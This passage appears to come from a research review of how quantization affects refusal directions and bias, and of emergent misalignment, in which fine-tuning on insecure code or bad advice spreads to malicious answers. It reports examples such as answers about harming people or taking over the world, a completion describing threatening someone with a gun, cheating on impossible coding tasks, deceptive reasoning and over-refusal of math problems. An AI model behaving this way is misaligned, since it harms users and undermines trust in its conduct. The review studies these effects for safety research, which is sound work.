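Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that a high similarity means little without knowing how much two estimates of the same direction would differ by chance. He gives a formula for the expected similarity between estimates from two halves of the prompts:

expected similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

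Here *n* is the number of prompts of each kind, *d* is the number of activations per token, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, measured in standard deviations of a single activation. Varshney writes that Chhabra and Khalili don't report *n*, but they describe using 128 training prompts of each kind. With *n* = 128 and Varshney's two estimates of ρ for Llama 2, the formula gives about 0.967 and 0.987. The reported 0.996 is higher than both, so Varshney's objection doesn't undermine that result much.

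In his own test, he detected a small change at 4 bits and none at 8 bits. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity between the original and 4-bit directions was 0.965, which corresponds to a turn of about 15°. By comparison, the similarity between directions from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model was 0.980.

The refusal direction can remain after quantization even when most refusals disappear. In Kadadekar's tests, quantizing Llama 3.2 1B with AWQ removed most of its refusals. Chhabra and Khalili tested larger models and gave no refusal rates for the quantized ones, so the comparison is indirect. One possible explanation is that quantization shifts the representations of harmful requests along the direction, toward those of harmless requests, without changing the direction's angle. The requests that the model refused most weakly would then be the first it stopped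 refusing.

Kaya measured this movement in the models whose responses to harmful requests had changed when they were quantized to 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B, which had become more likely to continue a harmful reply that was already started, moved along its original refusal direction toward answering. Halving the rounding error roughly halved the movement, and reversing the error produced a small movement the other way. Llama-3.2-3B, which had become less likely to comply with jailbreaks, moved slightly toward refusing.

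But how far the activations moved toward answering didn't reliably predict behavior. Qwen's activations moved even further on the jailbreak prompts, where its compliance didn't change significantly. In the forced-opening test, the activations of two other altered versions of Qwen moved nearly as far as the 4-bit model's, but neither version became more compliant. When Kaya doubled Llama's rounding error, the model's activations moved toward answering, yet it complied with jailbreaks even less often. Refusal must also depend on something besides the activations' position along this one direction, such as signals from other directions or changes in the layers that turn those signals into words.

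## Do other safety behaviors follow the same pattern?

Refusals tend to open with the same few words, but there is no stock reply for avoiding stereotypes, telling the truth or behaving decently. If models learned all of these behaviors as isolated exceptions, compression should damage them early, and training on one kind of conduct should barely affect the others.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

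Ferrara expected compression to do early damage to behaviors that training rarely reinforces, and his example was not volunteering stereotypes. His QuantiBias benchmark gives models 320 open-ended requests, in eight languages, that leave room for a stereotype. In one response, a heavily compressed model wrote in Russian that women have more developed emotional intelligence on average, a claim that a 4-bit version of the same model had declined to make.

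The main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B. Ferrara calculated the actual bits per weight from each file, because compressed models often keep some parts at higher precision. One version labeled 2-bit used 2.8 bits per weight. Qwen3-8B, which is related to the tested model, and Claude Sonnet 5, an unrelated model, judged the answers. All figures in the table are percentages except the bits in the top row.

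| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Bias avoided in multiple-choice questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| General knowledge questions correct | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Stereotyped answers, related judge | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
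| Stereotyped answers, independent judge | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |

Refusal held steady, but whether stereotyping increased depends on the judge. The rate nearly doubled under the related judge's scoring, but was much higher and hardly changed under the independent judge's. On a smaller sample, the related judge's scores didn't correlate with those of two independent judges, so its trend is weak evidence. The open-ended test also has no 16-bit result, so the uncompressed model may have produced just as many stereotypes. In a separate comparison of five model families, no family's results changed between 8 and 2 bits by more than the margin of error.

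A second bias test gives Ferrara better support. The independent judge found bias in 13.5% of about 960 answers at the 4-bit level and 23.0% at the 2-bit level, a rise too large to be chance. General knowledge fell by less than 2 points between those levels, so bias avoidance degraded before general ability on this test.

But Ferrara assumed, rather than measured, how often training had reinforced each of these behaviors. The length of the answers could also explain why bias rose in open-ended answers but not in multiple-choice questions. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a stereotype, and compression doubles that to 2%. The chance that an answer contains a stereotype would rise from 1% to 2% if it is one sentence long, but from about 10% to 18% if it is ten sentences long. Bias would then rise more in open-ended answers even if training had reinforced both behaviors equally.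 One of the five model families was OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so researchers could at least count its relevant examples.

### Truthfulness, hallucination and the choice of score

Abbas and colleagues tested three other behaviors in the small models whose refusals they had measured. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a hallucinated one, which sounds plausible but is made up. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. In the BBQ questions used here, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the unbiased choice is "unknown". The table shows the change in accuracy at 4 bits, in percentage points, with statistically significant changes in bold.

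| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.3 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | **+6.1** | +0.4 | **+2.6** |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | **−8.8** | −1.1 | **−0.8** |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.6 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | **+3.0** | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | **−2.8** | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | **−5.4** | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | **+9.7** | −0.6 | 0.0 |

On HaluEval, three models improved significantly and three got worse. SmolLM2-1.7B, which lost the most refusals, improved the most. TruthfulQA scores barely changed, although 3% to 8% of each model's answers switched between right and wrong. Most of these scores should have fallen if compression mainly erased learned exceptions.

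These results come from scoring each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to its text. Another common method lists the answers under letters and takes the most probable letter. When Abbas and colleagues rescored SmolLM2-1.7B's HaluEval answers with letters, its gain of nearly 10 points became a loss of 13.6. Averaging over both orders of the answers gave a loss of 7.3 points. Across all the models and tests they compared, the changes measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have reached about 0.77.

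Part of the disagreement comes from small models choosing answers by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came last. Quantization to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models chose the first answer, so on a test with lettered answers, a change in position preference can look like a change in truthfulness. Llama-3.2-1B's BBQ result didn't change at 4 bits, but this is weak evidence that quantization preserves unbiased behavior, because the model chose "unknown", the unbiased answer, for only 0.6% of these questions before compression.

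### Bad conduct that spreads

Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence about a model's general character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including answers about harming people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions picked afterward because their answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

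*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, which gave the model a good reason to write it. The model therefore probably generalized something the answers implied about its conduct, such as a willingness to harm users, rather than a habit of writing bad code.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained copies of each model on either insecure or secure code and compared how the copies completed 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly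 more misaligned in both training runs. Three other models did so in one run.

Bad advice can have this effect in smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers halved that rate by adding a direction for honesty from the original model to the fine-tuned model's activations. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, much as models that stop refusing after fine-tuning can still represent harm. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs instead of giving it answers to copy.

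Misbehavior doesn't spread evenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded models' internal activity on 822 test prompts before fine-tuning and computed

distance = 1 − cosine similarity(test prompt, average training prompt)

After fine-tuning, the models answered nearby prompts more harmfully than distant ones. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so single prompts are harder to predict. When Li and colleagues instead prompted models to act evil, harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance, so fine-tuning had not simply given the models an evil persona. Lu and colleagues described refusal as spreading similarly, to requests whose representations in the model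 resemble those of its training examples.

### Weights shared between kinds of bad advice

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues tested whether misalignment from different datasets depends on the same weights. The datasets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. For each dataset, they first pruned the weights behind the bad advice, using the same method as for harmful answers, and then fine-tuned the model.

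The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice, but it spread less to other topics. Pruning also worked across datasets in most cases. For example, removing weights found with medical advice reduced the misalignment caused by financial advice. Removing random weights did not help.

But all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found that the format matters. Training on the same content caused about half as much misalignment on average when they rewrote it as code instead of advice or chat. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions associated with misalignment from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. The weights that Orgad and colleagues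 found may therefore be specific to giving bad advice, rather than common to all misbehavior.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved on everything else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is much easier to reach than this narrow solution, by measures of efficiency and stability.

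An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose one weight makes all of a model's advice worse and another makes only its medical advice worse. The tendency to give bad medical advice is the sum of the two weights, and the tendency to give other bad advice is the first weight alone. Training on bad medical advice raises both weights equally from 0. When their sum reaches 1, each is at ½, so the tendency to give other bad advice is also ½. The narrow solution would keep the first weight at 0 and raise the second to 1. The medical data doesn't favor this solution, and it requires a larger overall change (the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead of ½). Training on good answers on other topics as well would favor it, because those answers would push the first weight back toward 0.

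Experiments on emergent misalignment often train models only on narrow data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that this is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in benign data.

Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution without adding other data. They trained a model on risky financial advice several times, changing how the size of the updates rose and fell during training. No run produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better. The search was limited, so it doesn't rule one out.

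The broad effect can still appear later than the narrow skill. In the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein found to become misaligned, training had taught an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. Stopping training at that point would have avoided most of the harm. The invented example can't explain this delay, because both tendencies grow together in it. However, there might also have been an earlier effect that was too small to detect.

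Some of the spread may come from safety training fading rather than from the model learning to misbehave. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people posted online to chemistry questions. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of insecure and secure code helps separate the two causes.

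### Good conduct spreads too

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with good behavior, run at OpenAI. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded beneficial behavior in them. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

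The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of those improvements were significant. It did significantly worse on one test. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Its score on a test based on Betley and colleagues' work rose from 84.0% to 87.7%, but this increase was not significant.

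The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial behavior, using a version of the data that covered many subjects, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. But the health data may have covered a wide range of behavior despite its narrow subject. Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis, for example, trains honesty, which deception tests also measure.

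Broad training in good conduct may also limit the spread of bad conduct. One model was trained on beneficial behavior in many subjects, then fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Its score on the general misalignment test, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.08, while the score of a comparison model given the same fine-tuning fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general.

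A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 answers about bioethics raised its alignment score on environmental policy from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed. The model's answers also became more coherent, so the higher score may partly reflect better writing.

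### From general conduct to refusal

Training on insecure code changed what a model wrote about betrayal, and rewarding good health advice reduced cheating on coding tasks. Neither would happen if models learned these behaviors as isolated exceptions, so at least some of what they learn about how to behave is general, even when the training data covers a single subject.

Refusal, though, has to be selective. A model can become more careless or more honest in every answer, but it becomes less useful if it refuses all kinds of requests more often. In the invented example, the easy solution is to change behavior everywhere, which for refusal means over-refusal. Xue and colleagues' model did this when it learned to refuse grade-school math problems. We can therefore learn little from emergent misalignment about how well a model learns to tell the requests it should refuse from the ones it should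 answer.

The behaviors also seem to depend on partly different weights. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights behind harmful answers to harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment. They did not run the same test with the weights behind refusal.

The most direct link to refusal comes from *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, in which Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing in particular areas, such as cybersecurity. This could also produce emergent misalignment, so refusal in one area is connected to a model's wider behavior. But the experiment shows the effects of removing refusal, and a model could misbehave broadly after losing some refusals even if it had not learned refusal as a general rule.
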